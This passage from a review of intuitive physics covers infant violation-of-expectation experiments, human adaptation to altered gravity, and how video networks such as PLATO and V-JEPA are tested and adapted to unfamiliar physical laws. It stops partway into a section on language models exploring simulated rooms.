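where *m* is the expected value, *s* is the value the senses report, and *σ*ₘ and *σ*ₛ measure the uncertainty of each. Take an expected value of 9.8 metres per second squared with an uncertainty of 0.5, as in the researchers' own simulation. People are poor at seeing acceleration, so suppose that the eyes report zero with an uncertainty of 5. The estimate is then 9.7, so the person sees the floating ball and still expects it to fall almost normally.

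On these figures, about a hundred separate sightings of floating objects would bring the estimate halfway to zero. The astronauts probably saw more than that in two weeks. Either their prior was much narrower than 0.5, or they did not treat a drifting pen as evidence about how a ball falls. Nobody has measured how precise the prior is, so the theory is better at describing the astronauts' behaviour than at predicting it.

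A strong prior could be innate or learned. Jörges and López-Moliner point both to evolution and to each person's lifelong experience of the same gravity, and mention mouse studies in which gravity during development may have mattered little for perceiving it later. Huang and Liu (2024), in *A stochastic world model on gravity for stability inference*, show how a learner could acquire the direction of gravity, though not its strength. Their program began by treating every direction as equally likely. It predicted how stacks of blocks would collapse, compared each prediction with what happened, and made directions that predicted badly less likely. It settled on directions spread around straight down with a standard deviation of 21.6 degrees, close to the 19.9 degrees found for ten adults who judged whether collapses looked normal. But the program could already simulate how solid blocks push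 one another, so it relied on knowledge like Spelke's principles to learn about gravity.

Other movements adapt to new gravity much faster than catching. According to Jörges and López-Moliner, people on aircraft that produce short periods of weightlessness quickly learn to grip objects with the right force. In *Blindfolded hypogravity adaptation differentially affects motor and cognitive systems*, blindfolded people jumped in simulated low gravity. After normal gravity returned, their calf muscles tensed less in advance than before, they jumped too low and they missed their target by more. They can hardly have believed that gravity was still low, so the after-effect is a sign of recalibration. Catching may adapt more slowly because it depends more on predicting how something else will move, whereas jumpers get feedback from their own bodies on every landing.

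### Surprise as a reason to learn

Seeing a single impossible event may show an infant that there is something to find out. Stahl and Feigenson (2015) tested this with 110 eleven-month-old infants in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*. Of the 40 infants in the first experiment, some saw a toy either stop at a wall or seem to pass through it. The others saw an experimenter hide a toy behind a screen, and the toy then turned up either there or behind a different screen. Every infant had ten seconds to look at the outcome, so those who saw a violation had no extra time to study the toy.

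The experimenter then moved the toy up and down for twelve seconds while a hidden speaker played a sound such as a squeak. Next, the infants saw this toy and a new one, first still and silent, then moving together while the sound played. An infant who had learned that the toy made the sound should look at it a larger share of the time once the sound began. Infants who had seen a violation of solidity or continuity did so, but those who had seen the ordinary events showed no sign of learning.

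When the researchers played a rattle at the test instead of the squeak, infants who had seen a violation did not turn towards the toy, which suggests that the violation had not simply made the toy more interesting. In a third experiment, the experimenter taught the sound with a new toy just after another toy had broken continuity, and the infants did not learn it. The benefit was therefore specific to the object that had broken the rule, and general excitement cannot explain it.

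In the fourth experiment, 40 infants saw a toy pass through a wall, or hang in the air after a hand pushed it off an edge, or behave normally in a similar event. They then had a minute to play with that toy and a new one. Infants who had seen a violation preferred the toy involved. Compared with infants who had seen a normal event, those whose toy had gone through a wall tended to bang it more, and those whose toy had floated tended to drop it more. Stahl and Feigenson interpret this as a simple form of hypothesis testing.

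Each of these groups contained only ten infants, and the dropping result fell just short of statistical significance. *Telling Apart Motor Noise and Exploratory Behavior, in Early Development* proposes that surprise may make infants try more varied actions, some of which turn out to be informative. That could explain why infants played more, but not why the kind of play matched the violation. Infants might also have been trying to repeat the strange event, without wondering about its cause.

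In *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, Perez and Feigenson (2022) tested whether infants stop exploring once they are given an explanation. They first repeated the solidity test with 46 infants of about eleven months. Those who saw the toy beyond the wall later explored it for 3.8 seconds longer than a new toy, and those who saw it stopped by the wall showed no preference. Another 20 infants saw the toy beyond the wall, and then the experimenter turned the wall round to reveal a large hole. These infants showed no preference for the toy. A further 20 infants also showed no preference, though this time the difference from the infants who had seen a solid wall was only borderline.

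The hole in the wall may have distracted infants from the toy, but Perez and Feigenson reply that infants looked at this wall for about as long as others had looked at the solid one. Among the 40 infants who saw the hole, those who looked at it longer were less interested in the toy, and this relationship did not appear with the solid wall. The correlation was modest, and an infant who found the hole especially interesting might also have forgotten the toy. Still, the simplest explanation of both results is that infants can use what they see after an event to make sense of it. On this account, they still expected solid things to stop one another but found a reason why this case was different. Wang and Goldman had earlier found that twelve-month-olds used such information when they received it before an event but not after, so infants may be able to use later information only when the explanation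 is very plain.

Infants can also use an adult's surprise to predict an unexpected event. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Wu, Merrick and Gweon (2024) tested 156 infants aged 12 to 18 months. An experimenter drew a ball from a box of red and white balls and reacted to it before showing it. If she looked unsurprised, infants looked longer when the ball was the rarer colour. If she looked surprised, this preference disappeared or reversed. The infants changed their prediction about one ball, which does not require changing any belief about boxes.

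### Covers that hide too much or too little

An explanation was easy to find when the wall had a hole. Wang studied what infants learn when a rule is broken the same way every time and they see no reason for it. In her experiments, a hand lowered a cover over a red cylinder that rose 16 centimetres above the stage. The cylinder disappeared completely under a cover 6.5 centimetres tall, but its bottom 10 centimetres still showed under a cover 18 centimetres tall. A hidden assistant produced both effects by moving the cylinder through a hole in the stage floor. The infants had seen the experimenter pat a similar cylinder to show that it was rigid.

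After three pairs of these events, the infants saw one event with each cover. In one version, the cylinder disappeared under both covers, so the tall cover behaved as a real one would, but not as it had before. In another version, the bottom of the cylinder showed under both covers, so the short cover behaved differently from before. If infants had learned the false rule, they should look longer at the cover whose outcome had changed.

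There were 16 infants in each row of the table, which gives average looking times in seconds:

| Age in months | What the infants saw | Changed outcome | Unchanged outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3½ | false rule, then cylinder always hidden | 38.7 | 27.7 |
| 6½ | false rule, then cylinder always hidden | 21.6 | 21.8 |
| 3½ | false rule, then cylinder always partly visible | 36.0 | 22.9 |
| 6½ | false rule, then cylinder always partly visible | 21.1 | 23.6 |
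| 6½ | cylinder shrinks and grows, then false rule | 28.5 | 21.1 |
| 6½ | true rule | 26.7 | 19.3 |
| 3½ | three blocks of equal height, then false rule | 40.0 | 28.1 |
| 3½ | three blocks of different heights, then false rule | 25.3 | 29.8 |

The younger infants noticed the change and the older ones did not. Wang's explanation is that infants of three and a half months registered only which cover went with which outcome, and this was enough because the pattern never varied. Infants of six and a half months also looked for the feature that predicted the outcome, and found that it was height. But they expected solid things to keep their size, so a tall cover ought to hide more than a short one. Because they could not explain why it hid less, they did not adopt the rule. In terms of explanation-based learning, knowledge that normally helps infants reject coincidences made them reject a pattern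 that was reliable in the laboratory.

If this is right, removing the contradiction should help the older infants. Before some of them learned the false rule, Wang showed them a hand pressing the cylinder down to 5 centimetres. The cylinder then seemed to grow by itself to 25 centimetres. A cylinder that changes height could fit under a short cover and stick out from a tall one. These infants then noticed the change, as did others who had learned the true rule. Drawing attention to height should also make the younger infants do worse. Those who first saw three blocks of different heights no longer noticed the change, while those who saw three equal blocks did.

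Equal looking may not mean that the older infants had learned nothing. In the tests of the false rule, the changed outcome was always physically possible and the unchanged one was always impossible. An infant who had learned the rule but still found the impossible outcome odd would have a reason to look longer at each outcome, and the two reasons might cancel out. This would also fit the results with the changing cylinder and the three blocks. But if this were the explanation, the infants who learned the true rule should have shown an especially large difference, because for them the changed outcome was both new and impossible. Their difference was 7.4 seconds, the same as for infants who had seen the cylinder change height. With 16 infants in a group this is weak evidence, but it favours Wang's explanation. On either account, what the older infants knew about objects interfered with the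 false rule.

Of the 32 older infants who saw the false rule without an explanation, 16 stayed interested through the second pair of events, and 13 of those looked longer at the changed outcome. Only 3 of the 16 whose interest fell did the same. Wang divided the infants this way after seeing the results, and suggests that those who stayed interested may have been learning the pattern without trying to explain it. *Exploring individual differences in infants' looking preferences for impossible events* also reports that infants vary greatly in how much impossible events interest them.

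The younger infants seem to have learned an exception for one object only. When the test used a cylinder with blue and yellow stripes instead of the red one, they did not notice the change. This result gives no reason to think that they had given up any principle about solid things. The older infants did not extend the true rule to the striped cylinder either, perhaps because they had seen only one example of it. The chicks that saw objects reappear in the wrong place thousands of times did not learn even a local exception, though their task was to search for a companion, not just to watch.

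### Four counterexamples on a screen

Four-year-olds and adults can say what they expect, so researchers can ask them directly whether seeing a violation has changed their expectations. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, showed people short animations in which objects broke one of three principles. An object rolled behind a screen and appeared beyond a wall that should have stopped it, went behind one screen and appeared behind another, or set a second object moving without touching it. Each person saw four or six examples for each principle. These violations were shown to 78 adults and 36 children aged four to six. Comparison groups saw ordinary events or events with the outcomes hidden.

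Participants then predicted, without feedback, what would happen to new objects, choosing between an ordinary outcome and one that broke the rule. The comparison groups mostly predicted that objects would obey the principles. Those who had seen violations mostly predicted more violations, and four examples were as effective as six. The children's answers were less consistent, and they adopted the new rules for solidity and continuity less often than adults did.

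People extended the new rules to other objects and to doors in place of screens. They did so less often when the event was different, such as when they had seen things pass through an upright wall and then had to predict whether something would pass through a horizontal one. If they had come to believe that solid things in general can pass through one another, they should have applied that belief equally to both walls.

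The participants' explanations suggest that they reasoned in different ways. About a third accepted that the object had broken the principle, and adults who did so were more likely to predict further violations. Somewhat fewer than half proposed a hidden cause. One adult suggested "an underground passage", and a child said that "maybe the screens are magic". A few adults thought that someone had edited the videos, and some pointed only to the pattern. Someone who expects the pattern to continue can choose the impossible outcome without changing their beliefs about objects.

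People watched these events on screens, where they have seen cartoon characters walk through walls and know that pictures can be faked. Liu and Xu give two interpretations. The principles may be less fixed than Spelke supposes, and perhaps learned. Alternatively, people may have learned that this screen has its own rules while still expecting real walls to be solid. The second interpretation accounts for the speed of the change. Someone who already thinks that a screen can have its own physics needs few examples to learn its rules, like the learner in the earlier Bayesian example, who needed to see only one object rise in an unfamiliar place. When Huang and Liu turned their virtual scene upside down so that the blocks fell upwards, adults likewise accepted upward collapses as normal, with nearly the same tolerance for tilt as before.

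How easily people change their expectations is also weak evidence of whether the principles are innate. Liu and Xu regard the expectation that light comes from above as innate, yet they cite evidence that adults quickly shift it after learning by touch that the light comes from another direction. Astronauts still timed their catches for Earth's gravity after two weeks without it, although infants seem to acquire much of what they know about gravity over several months. How hard an expectation is to change may depend more on whether a person is predicting in words or moving a hand, and on whether the new conditions look like a separate place, than on whether the expectation is innate or learned.

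To test whether people would give up the principles altogether, researchers need to show them real objects that violate the principles in full view, with no hidden passages that could explain the violations. Liu and Xu have begun such a study with infants, who have had less time than adults to learn that some places have their own rules. They report preliminary results in which infants suspended both physical and psychological principles. If the finding holds up, the next step is to test whether the infants still expect walls to be solid at home.

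## From 2018: artificial systems given infant tests

Nobody has recorded the months of experience an infant has before a laboratory test, but the designers of a neural network know every video they trained it on. Researchers who raise a chick in a closed chamber similarly know what it has seen. If a network comes to expect what infants expect, its designers can say what was enough to produce that expectation.

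### From looking time to prediction error

In a machine version of violation of expectation, a system receives the first part of a video and predicts the rest. Researchers then measure how far its prediction is from the frames that follow. This prediction error, which many researchers call surprise, takes the place of an infant's looking time. If the system has learned that objects persist, the error should be larger when an object vanishes than in a matched video where it stays. Luis Piloto's group at the AI company DeepMind adapted the method in *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology* (2018). In parallel, Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018) published a set of animated test videos, IntPhys, in *IntPhys 2019*.

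In one kind of IntPhys video, a screen rises in front of one or two objects and comes down again. At its highest point the screen hides everything, so the makers could cut the video there and join either beginning to either ending. Suppose a system makes these errors on the four resulting videos (the numbers are invented):

| Before the screen rises | After it comes down | Event | Prediction error |
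|---|---|---|---|
| two objects | two objects | possible | 0.42 |
| two objects | one object | impossible | 0.37 |
| one object | one object | possible | 0.30 |
| one object | two objects | impossible | 0.47 |

The first two videos form a pair that differs only in whether an object has vanished. The system's prediction error is smaller for the impossible video, but this may only mean that one object is easier to predict than two. The other pair has the opposite bias. Adding the errors separately for the possible and impossible videos cancels the two biases, because both types contain the same frames overall. The total error is higher for the impossible videos (0.84) than for the possible ones (0.72), so the system gets this set right, which it would do half the time by guessing.

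Riochet and colleagues warn that a system could pass the tests and still be unable to use what it has learned, for example to answer a question about the scene. Two-year-olds who search for a ball in the wrong place have a similar problem.

### Systems with objects built in

Riochet and colleagues trained two networks to predict the outlines of objects some frames ahead, using 21 hours of animated video that showed only physically possible events. Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022) report in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* that these networks reacted to violations of physics in only a minority of the categories tested.

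In 2019, Kevin Smith, Spelke and colleagues took the opposite approach and built most of the physics into a system called ADEPT. According to *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*, one part of ADEPT divides each frame into objects and treats everything except the screens as a rough ellipsoid. The other part uses a physics simulator to track where the objects could be, and updates these guesses with each new frame. ADEPT shows that something like core knowledge can work in a program, but it doesn't show where such knowledge comes from, because its designers supplied the simulator.

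Adults also seem to simplify shapes. In an experiment with 178 people, one shape moved towards another that had disappeared, and participants pressed a key when they thought the two had met. They pressed about 31 milliseconds earlier when the hidden shape had a hollow on the side facing the collision, as though they had filled it in. Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues (2026) found in *Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* that networks trained to outline objects came closest to this behaviour partway through training, before their outlines became precise. Rough object representations like ADEPT's can therefore also arise through learning.

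DeepMind's PLATO, which Piloto and colleagues described in 2022, lies between the two approaches. The designers gave it the outline of each object in every frame, and a label showing which object was which from one frame to the next. It had to learn everything else. PLATO turns each object into a code of 16 numbers, keeps a separate memory for each, and learns how the objects affect one another by predicting the next frame. For comparison, the researchers built a network that turned the whole scene into a single code of 128 numbers, the same total capacity. The table gives the percentage of test sets each got right:

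| Principle | PLATO | Single code for the scene |
|---|---|---|
| continuity | 89 | 71 |
| solidity | 72 | 50 |
| object persistence | 68 | 51 |
| objects keep their shape | 66 | 49 |
| inertia | 73 | 69 |

The continuity test used a ball that passed behind two pillars without appearing between them, an anomaly that infants notice at two and a half months. The single-code network's score for inertia varied so much between training runs that it was not reliably above chance.

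PLATO averaged about 75% after 28 hours of video, but showed no effect when the researchers skipped the training on how objects move. So dividing scenes into objects helped PLATO learn physics but did not give it that knowledge by itself. The trained model also got 97% of one set of drawbridge videos and 79% of another right without further training.

The labels gave PLATO more help than a baby gets. Riochet and colleagues had shuffled theirs from frame to frame, because learning about persistence includes learning to recognise that the ball coming out from behind a screen is the one that went in. Susan Hespos, who had studied infants' expectations about liquids, told Scientific American that PLATO's results showed that learning from experience can achieve a lot but has limits.

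### Learning from ordinary video

In 2025 a network without built-in objects passed the IntPhys tests almost perfectly. Researchers at Meta had trained the network, V-JEPA, on internet videos of people cooking, playing sports and handling things. During training, they hid part of each video and had the network predict the missing part. It predicted features, which are the numbers its own encoder produces to describe a video, rather than pixels. If *x* is the visible part and *y* the hidden part, training reduces

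| *p*(*f*(*x*)) − *f*′(*y*) |,

where *f* is the encoder, *p* predicts the missing features, and *f*′ is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. A network that predicts features can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact flutter of leaves. For the test, *x* is the beginning of a video and *y* is what follows, and the same difference serves as the prediction error.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) reports that V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs. V-JEPA scored 66% on GRASP, which also uses animations, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses filmed scenes. A network that predicted pixels did little better than untrained networks, as did two large language models of the time that accepted video. A smaller V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique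 video still scored above 70% on every physical principle in IntPhys. The researchers concluded that a general learning principle is enough and that core knowledge need not be hardwired.

V-JEPA did not learn the principles in the order infants do. On GRASP, a smaller version scored 98% on support, 75% on gravity, 71% on persistence and 65% on continuity. On solidity and collisions it was not reliably better than untrained networks. Infants react to violations of solidity and continuity months before they react to a ball left hanging in the air behind a screen. V-JEPA's scores on GRASP largely fit Spelke's earlier argument that a learner who started from appearances would grasp gravity before continuity. The comparison is rough, because the videos for different principles may not be equally hard, and on InfLevel V-JEPA did no better than untrained networks on gravity. Garrido and colleagues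 suggest that V-JEPA does poorly on interactions between objects because such events are rare in its training videos, or because it processes only three or four seconds at a time.

The scores also depend on the length of the opening segment, and the researchers used whichever length gave the best score for each model and principle. When *Time-JEPA* (2026) used the same settings for every model, V-JEPA scored only 50.7% on GRASP. Those settings may have suited V-JEPA badly, so the earlier score was not necessarily inflated, but the result on GRASP is sensitive to the settings.

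### A harder test

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, made 1,416 videos that were more realistic, many with a moving camera, and kept objects out of sight for longer. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. It should change direction if a brick is in the way and carry on if not. The impossible videos swap these outcomes, so the ball passes through the brick or turns for no reason. V-JEPA's score fell from 98% on the old test to 54% on the new one. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5%, and the best language model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 56%. These were each model's best results over several settings. Human annotators scored 96%.

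Later work has looked for physical information inside video networks by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the networks' features. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), every network scored between about 55% and 68% on IntPhys 2. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports 78% for V-JEPA 2 with a probe that tracked how features changed over time, but only 41% with a simpler one. All of its scores are multiples of 1/51, so the test set probably had only 51 items, and differences of several points could be chance. A probe also learns from videos labelled possible or impossible, and infants receive no such labels. A probe's success shows that a network's features contain the physical information, but not that the network uses it to predict what happens next.

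### Does a larger error mean surprise?

Critics of the drawbridge experiment suspected that infants simply liked movement, and a similar problem affects tests of networks. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?*, showed V-JEPA 2 a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a hole. In each case the ball either stopped at the level of the platform or fell past it. V-JEPA 2's prediction error was larger on average when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform to stop it, so the error depended on the kind of motion rather than on whether it was possible. In another test with a smaller version of the network, repeating a single frame produced a larger error than the original moving video.

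Responding only to the kind of motion does not explain V-JEPA's success on the original IntPhys, because a network that did so would get one pair in each set right and the other wrong, scoring 50%. The matched videos control for this, as control groups do in infant studies. But a large prediction error on a single video is weak evidence that the video is impossible. When Hristov and colleagues set a cutoff using other scenes and called every video above it impossible, they wrongly rejected about 69% of the possible ones.

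A network can also choose the right video for the wrong reason. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked the place and time at which each violation became visible, then measured the error only there. They tested a V-JEPA network early in its training on video from cameras worn by children. Of the 66 video pairs that the network got right by the usual score, 19 were wrong when only the marked area counted, because the larger error came from another part of the picture. For another 24 pairs, the marked area gave the right answer but the full picture did not.

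### Training on what children see

Most of these networks learned from videos that adults filmed for other adults. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) instead trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours, scored 52% in the same comparison. Since neither a child's view nor a huge amount of video helped, Su and colleagues argued that networks may also need information about movement and action, which children get by moving and handling things.

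The evidence for this is weak. When every network scores near chance, the test cannot show which kind of training is better. Su and colleagues acknowledge that 472 hours is far less than a child sees, and that the cameras miss much of what a child experiences. Their proposal must also account for babies who react to hidden objects before they can pick anything up, although those babies have been moving their eyes and limbs since birth.

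The zero-shot world model of Aw and colleagues, which learned from children's video to pick out objects, gives some reason to think that the learning method matters as much as the data. The researchers also tested it on short scenes in which a hand moved one or two objects. In some scenes one object pushed another, and in others the hand pulled away a support. The model got nearly all of these right, even when it had trained on 132 hours of video from one child, in a single pass and roughly in order of the child's age. V-JEPA 2 did about as well after training on internet video, but not after training on the same children's video.

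This physics test was easier than IntPhys 2. The researchers showed the network where the hand would end up, and counted a prediction as correct if it was closer to the real later frame than the earlier frame was. A network could pass by predicting that the right thing would move in roughly the right direction. The test also did not cover object persistence.

During training, the network neared its best score on physics much earlier than its best score on dividing scenes into objects. This seems to be evidence against Spelke's argument that a learner must divide the scene first. Aw and colleagues warn that the order may only reflect how hard each test was, and a network could do well on a simple scene with a hand while still drawing objects poorly.

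They call their position "architectural nativism". In their model, the network's structure, its learning rule and the procedures for querying it would be innate, and what it learns about objects would come from experience. Their rule that parts that move together form one object is close to Spelke's principle of cohesion, so the disagreement is partly about whether such a rule counts as knowledge of objects.

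Xu and Cai's network learned from the same children's video as the full zero-shot world model, but with V-JEPA's method. By the end of training, it still scored about 50% on PLATO's test videos and in the mid-50s on IntPhys. Children's video alone may teach too little, but the low scores could also be because the network was much smaller than the V-JEPA that learned from internet video and saw about a hundredth as many clips during training.

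### Teaching object persistence directly

A designer who only wants a system to keep track of hidden objects can train it on many examples. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 programs that each produced thousands of animated scenes about object persistence or solidity. In one scene, three balls roll into a tunnel, and in another, a ball sits under one of three cups on a turntable. The researchers trained a video-generating network on 1.5 million five-second scenes, or about 2,000 hours, to generate the second half of each scene from the first.

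Twenty people then compared videos by 14 systems without knowing which system had made each one. The trained network came third overall. The results imply that raters would prefer it about 78% of the time to the next best system that also continued a video from its last frame. It ranked between first and third on tasks with hidden objects but eighth on collisions.

It is unclear how much of this success came from the new training. The comparison did not include the same network before training. The test scenes also came from the same 150 programs as the training scenes, so a network could do well by learning how those particular scenes end. The two highest-ranked systems had not trained on the scenes, though they had the easier task of regenerating the whole event instead of continuing it. The raters also judged how natural the motion looked and whether the video matched a written description,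 so the ranking does not measure persistence alone.

### From networks to infants

V-JEPA's success is evidence that it is possible to learn about hidden objects just by watching, but it does not show that infants learn this way. The chicks in Wood's experiments searched correctly for a hidden object although they had never seen one object hide another. Babies could likewise expect hidden objects to persist without having learned this from seeing things hidden, even if it can be learned from video.

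To use a network as evidence about infants, researchers have to compare what each has seen. Aw and colleagues assume that a young child is awake for about ten hours a day. On that basis, the training videos amount to:

| System | Different video it learned from | Equivalent waking time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLATO, smallest successful version | 28 hours | 3 days | about 75% on its own tests |
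| V-JEPA, reduced data | 128 hours | 2 weeks | over 70% on IntPhys |
| V-JEPA on three children's video | 472 hours | 7 weeks | 50% on IntPhys 2 |
| Zero-shot world model | 868 hours | 3 months | near 100% on short hand scenes |
| V-JEPA on tutorial videos | 15 years | 36 years | about 85% on IntPhys |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1.7 million hours | over 400 years | 57.5% on IntPhys 2 |

V-JEPA's 128 hours of video are fewer than the 750 or so waking hours a baby has had by two and a half months, but the two amounts are hard to compare. The researchers kept the total amount of training the same when they reduced the data, so the network went through the 128 hours about 2,000 times. A baby sees each event once, though its brain may replay some of it later. People who film tutorials also keep the important object in view and in focus, whereas a young baby sees a blurred scene that shifts whenever its head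 moves. But the baby has two eyes, can choose where to look, and feels what it touches. PLATO's 28 hours are even harder to compare, because its designers had already divided the scenes into objects.

Carey found no example of a learner that gets from regularities to objects, and V-JEPA comes closer to being one than any earlier network. Starting from pixels, it learned to tell most possible events from impossible ones when objects went out of sight. But a baby with the concept of an object can use it in new ways, such as reaching for a toy in the dark. V-JEPA only takes in video and does not act, and the simulated chicks of Pak and colleagues often failed to use what similar networks can learn.

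A network's failure is weak evidence that infants must have innate knowledge, because a different learning method might succeed with the same data, as the zero-shot world model did where V-JEPA 2 failed. Evidence that infants learn the way a network does would have to come from details, such as whether both acquire the principles in the same order and make the same mistakes. For example, a network trained only on what babies see might go through a stage of predicting that a box will stay up if it touches a platform anywhere, as three-month-olds do. Aw and colleagues say that such comparisons will need tests designed for both children and networks.

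## From 2019: artificial systems under changed physical laws

Researchers trained and tested V-JEPA on videos that follow the same physical laws. A system that can only repeat the regularities in its training videos will fail when objects behave differently. In 2019 Fabien Baradel and colleagues published CoPhy, an early test of whether a system can adjust. The system watched one simulated event, such as a tower of blocks falling, and then predicted what would have happened from a different starting arrangement. To predict well, it had to use the first event to work out properties it could not see, such as how heavy each block was.

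### Three kinds of unfamiliar physics

Weaker gravity only changes the value of a quantity the learner already uses. Things still fall, but the learner has to find out how fast. Infants can make this sort of adjustment by eleven months, as when they judged how far cylinders of different sizes should knock a toy bug. Adults do not always adjust. Astronauts in orbit, for example, kept timing their catches for Earth's gravity.

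If red bodies attract one another, familiar objects follow a new law. The learner has to notice that colour matters and then find out how the pull changes with distance. The closest infant experiment is Wang's, in which younger infants registered a false rule about covers and older ones did not. This attraction would also break the contact principle, which infants seem to hold, although an adult who has played with magnets would find it less strange. Whether a change is a new law or a broken principle therefore depends partly on what the learner already believes.

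Objects that teleport are hard to learn about because they break continuity. Four-month-olds who see an apparent jump conclude that there are two objects, and a learner who does this will never collect evidence of teleporting. The chicks raised with hidden objects that changed places did not adapt either, but the adults Liu and Xu tested soon came to predict more violations on a screen, as did the children to a lesser extent.

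### Inferring hidden properties from a short interaction

A person can find out whether an opaque bottle is full by picking it up. In *PhysiCalWorld*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) gave a world model a similar way to find out about a new setting. A simulated robot first makes some exploratory movements, which can be random. A small network compresses the recording of them into a single token, a list of numbers, which the world model uses for every prediction of what happens next. The model's weights, the connection strengths it learned in training, do not change.

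For training, the researchers sorted recordings into groups made under the same hidden physics. The system took a clip *C* from one recording and had to predict a step in another recording from the same group. If *z(t)* is the network's description of the scene at step *t* and *a(t)* is the robot's action, training reduces

‖ *f*(*z(t)*, *a(t)*, *g(C)*) − *z(t+1)* ‖²,

where *g* turns the clip into the token and *f* makes the prediction. The clip helps mainly by revealing the physics that the two recordings share, so the network learns to extract this without anyone telling it the mass or the friction.

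The researchers trained the system on 135 combinations of hidden properties in each of four simulated environments and tested it on 15 new ones. The table gives the percentage of 75 tasks in which the robot reached its goal using the system's predictions:

| Task | Hidden property | No interaction | Short interaction | Given the true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| push a T-shaped block | centre of mass | 53.3 | 62.7 | 60.0 |
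| move a two-jointed arm | resistance in the joints | 52.0 | 61.3 | 86.7 |
| bounce a ball into a cup | energy lost in the bounce | 44.0 | 80.0 | 86.7 |
| slide a puck to a target | mass, friction and air drag | 26.7 | 56.0 | 66.7 |

The improvements with the ball and the puck were large. With the block and the arm, the robot succeeded on only seven more tasks out of 75, which could be chance, though the system's predictions of the scene improved in all four environments. When the researchers set the resistance in one of the arm's joints outside the training range, the version given the true value became much less accurate, while the version that used the interaction still performed well.

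The system resembles the Bayesian learner who needed to see only one object move in an unfamiliar place. It learned in training that some property varies between settings but stays fixed within each. If the property changed midway, the token would be out of date, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. Nothing in its training would lead it to look for a kind of difference that never occurred there, such as red bodies attracting each other.

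Gu and Yan (2026) tested how much this variety in training matters in *FoLaSim*. They simulated pairs of machines that looked different but responded to forces in the same way, and pairs that looked the same but differed in density. If friction rises in proportion to density, a denser machine swings freely just as a lighter one does, but the same push moves it less. Before predicting a machine's motion, a network saw a recording of either a different-looking machine with the same physics or an identical-looking machine with different physics. The recording with matching physics helped more in only two of five training runs when the network had trained at one density, but in all five when it had trained at three. The effect was smaller and less consistent when they repeated the experiment with a robot arm.

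They also tested four large video models without further training, and none adjusted correctly to a change of density. The three that could use an earlier recording gained more when it showed a machine that looked the same than when it showed one that behaved the same. The machines were unlike anything the models normally handle, and some models drew robot arms into the scene, so the test may not show what the models can do in ordinary settings.

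### Retraining on a few examples

A designer can also change the network's weights by fine-tuning it, or continuing its training on new examples. In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning to correct how video generators show falling balls. They measured the height *h* and time *t* of each fall and calculated the effective gravity, 2*h*/*t*². For Wan 5B, a generator with five billion weights, the average was 1.81 metres per second squared, close to the Moon's gravity. At that rate a ball takes 1.5 seconds to fall two metres, instead of the 0.64 seconds it takes on Earth. Stating the drop height and the ball's size in the instructions raised the average only to 2.06.

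A video doesn't specify its scale of length or time, so the generated motion might be correct at a different scale. To rule this out, the researchers dropped two balls from different heights in the same scene. At any scale and strength of gravity, the ratio of the squared falling times should equal the ratio of the heights. The generators failed this test too, and in some of them the higher ball took longer than the lower one to cover the same distance.

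The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the network, on 100 simulated clips of a single falling ball. This raised Wan 5B's average gravity to 6.43, though individual videos ranged from 1.24 to 16.64. In the two-ball test, the average difference between the balls' times over the same distance shrank from about four frames to one. Motion down slopes also looked more realistic, although the training clips included neither slopes nor pairs of balls. Thozhiyoor and colleagues suspect that the network already contained the relevant knowledge but gave it too little weight.

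The adapter moved the generator towards Earth's gravity, which most of its original training videos presumably showed, so this experiment does not show whether a few examples could teach it an unfamiliar gravity. *PhysEditWorld* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this by replaying recorded game scenes under gravity from 0.05 to 20 times Earth's. Before fine-tuning, the requested gravity had almost no effect on the output of a five-billion-weight Wan generator. After fine-tuning on 1,530 clips, objects in its videos fell faster when stronger gravity was requested. But the published measurements come from one scene at three settings, and the estimated acceleration rose only 3.5-fold while the requested gravity rose 40-fold.

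Fine-tuning can also degrade what a network has learned. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, studied a network that had learned to predict planetary orbits. When they left its weights alone and trained only a linear readout, the readout's estimates of gravitational force correlated at 0.91 with the true values in 50 tests outside the training range. When they fine-tuned the whole network to output the force, the correlation was 0.05. After fine-tuning, the network's internal activity carried less information about a planet's speed and distance from the star, but as much about the star's mass as before.

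Every star in the fine-tuning examples had the same mass, so the narrow data may have done more harm than fine-tuning itself. By contrast, people who practised hitting balls that did not speed up kept their timing for normal balls. An adapter offers some of the same protection, because it leaves the original weights in place and the designer can remove it.

### Experimenting to find a hidden law

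Designers decided what each of the systems above should learn about. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (October 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues tested whether language models would find an altered law without knowing that there was one. They placed 12 models in simulated rooms containing balls and boxes, and told them to explore freely and report what they learned. One of the 15 rooms had ordinary physics, and the others each had one altered law. A model had up to 100 turns to push, throw, hold or release objects, wait, or build apparatus. Its observations were text giving each object's position and motion.

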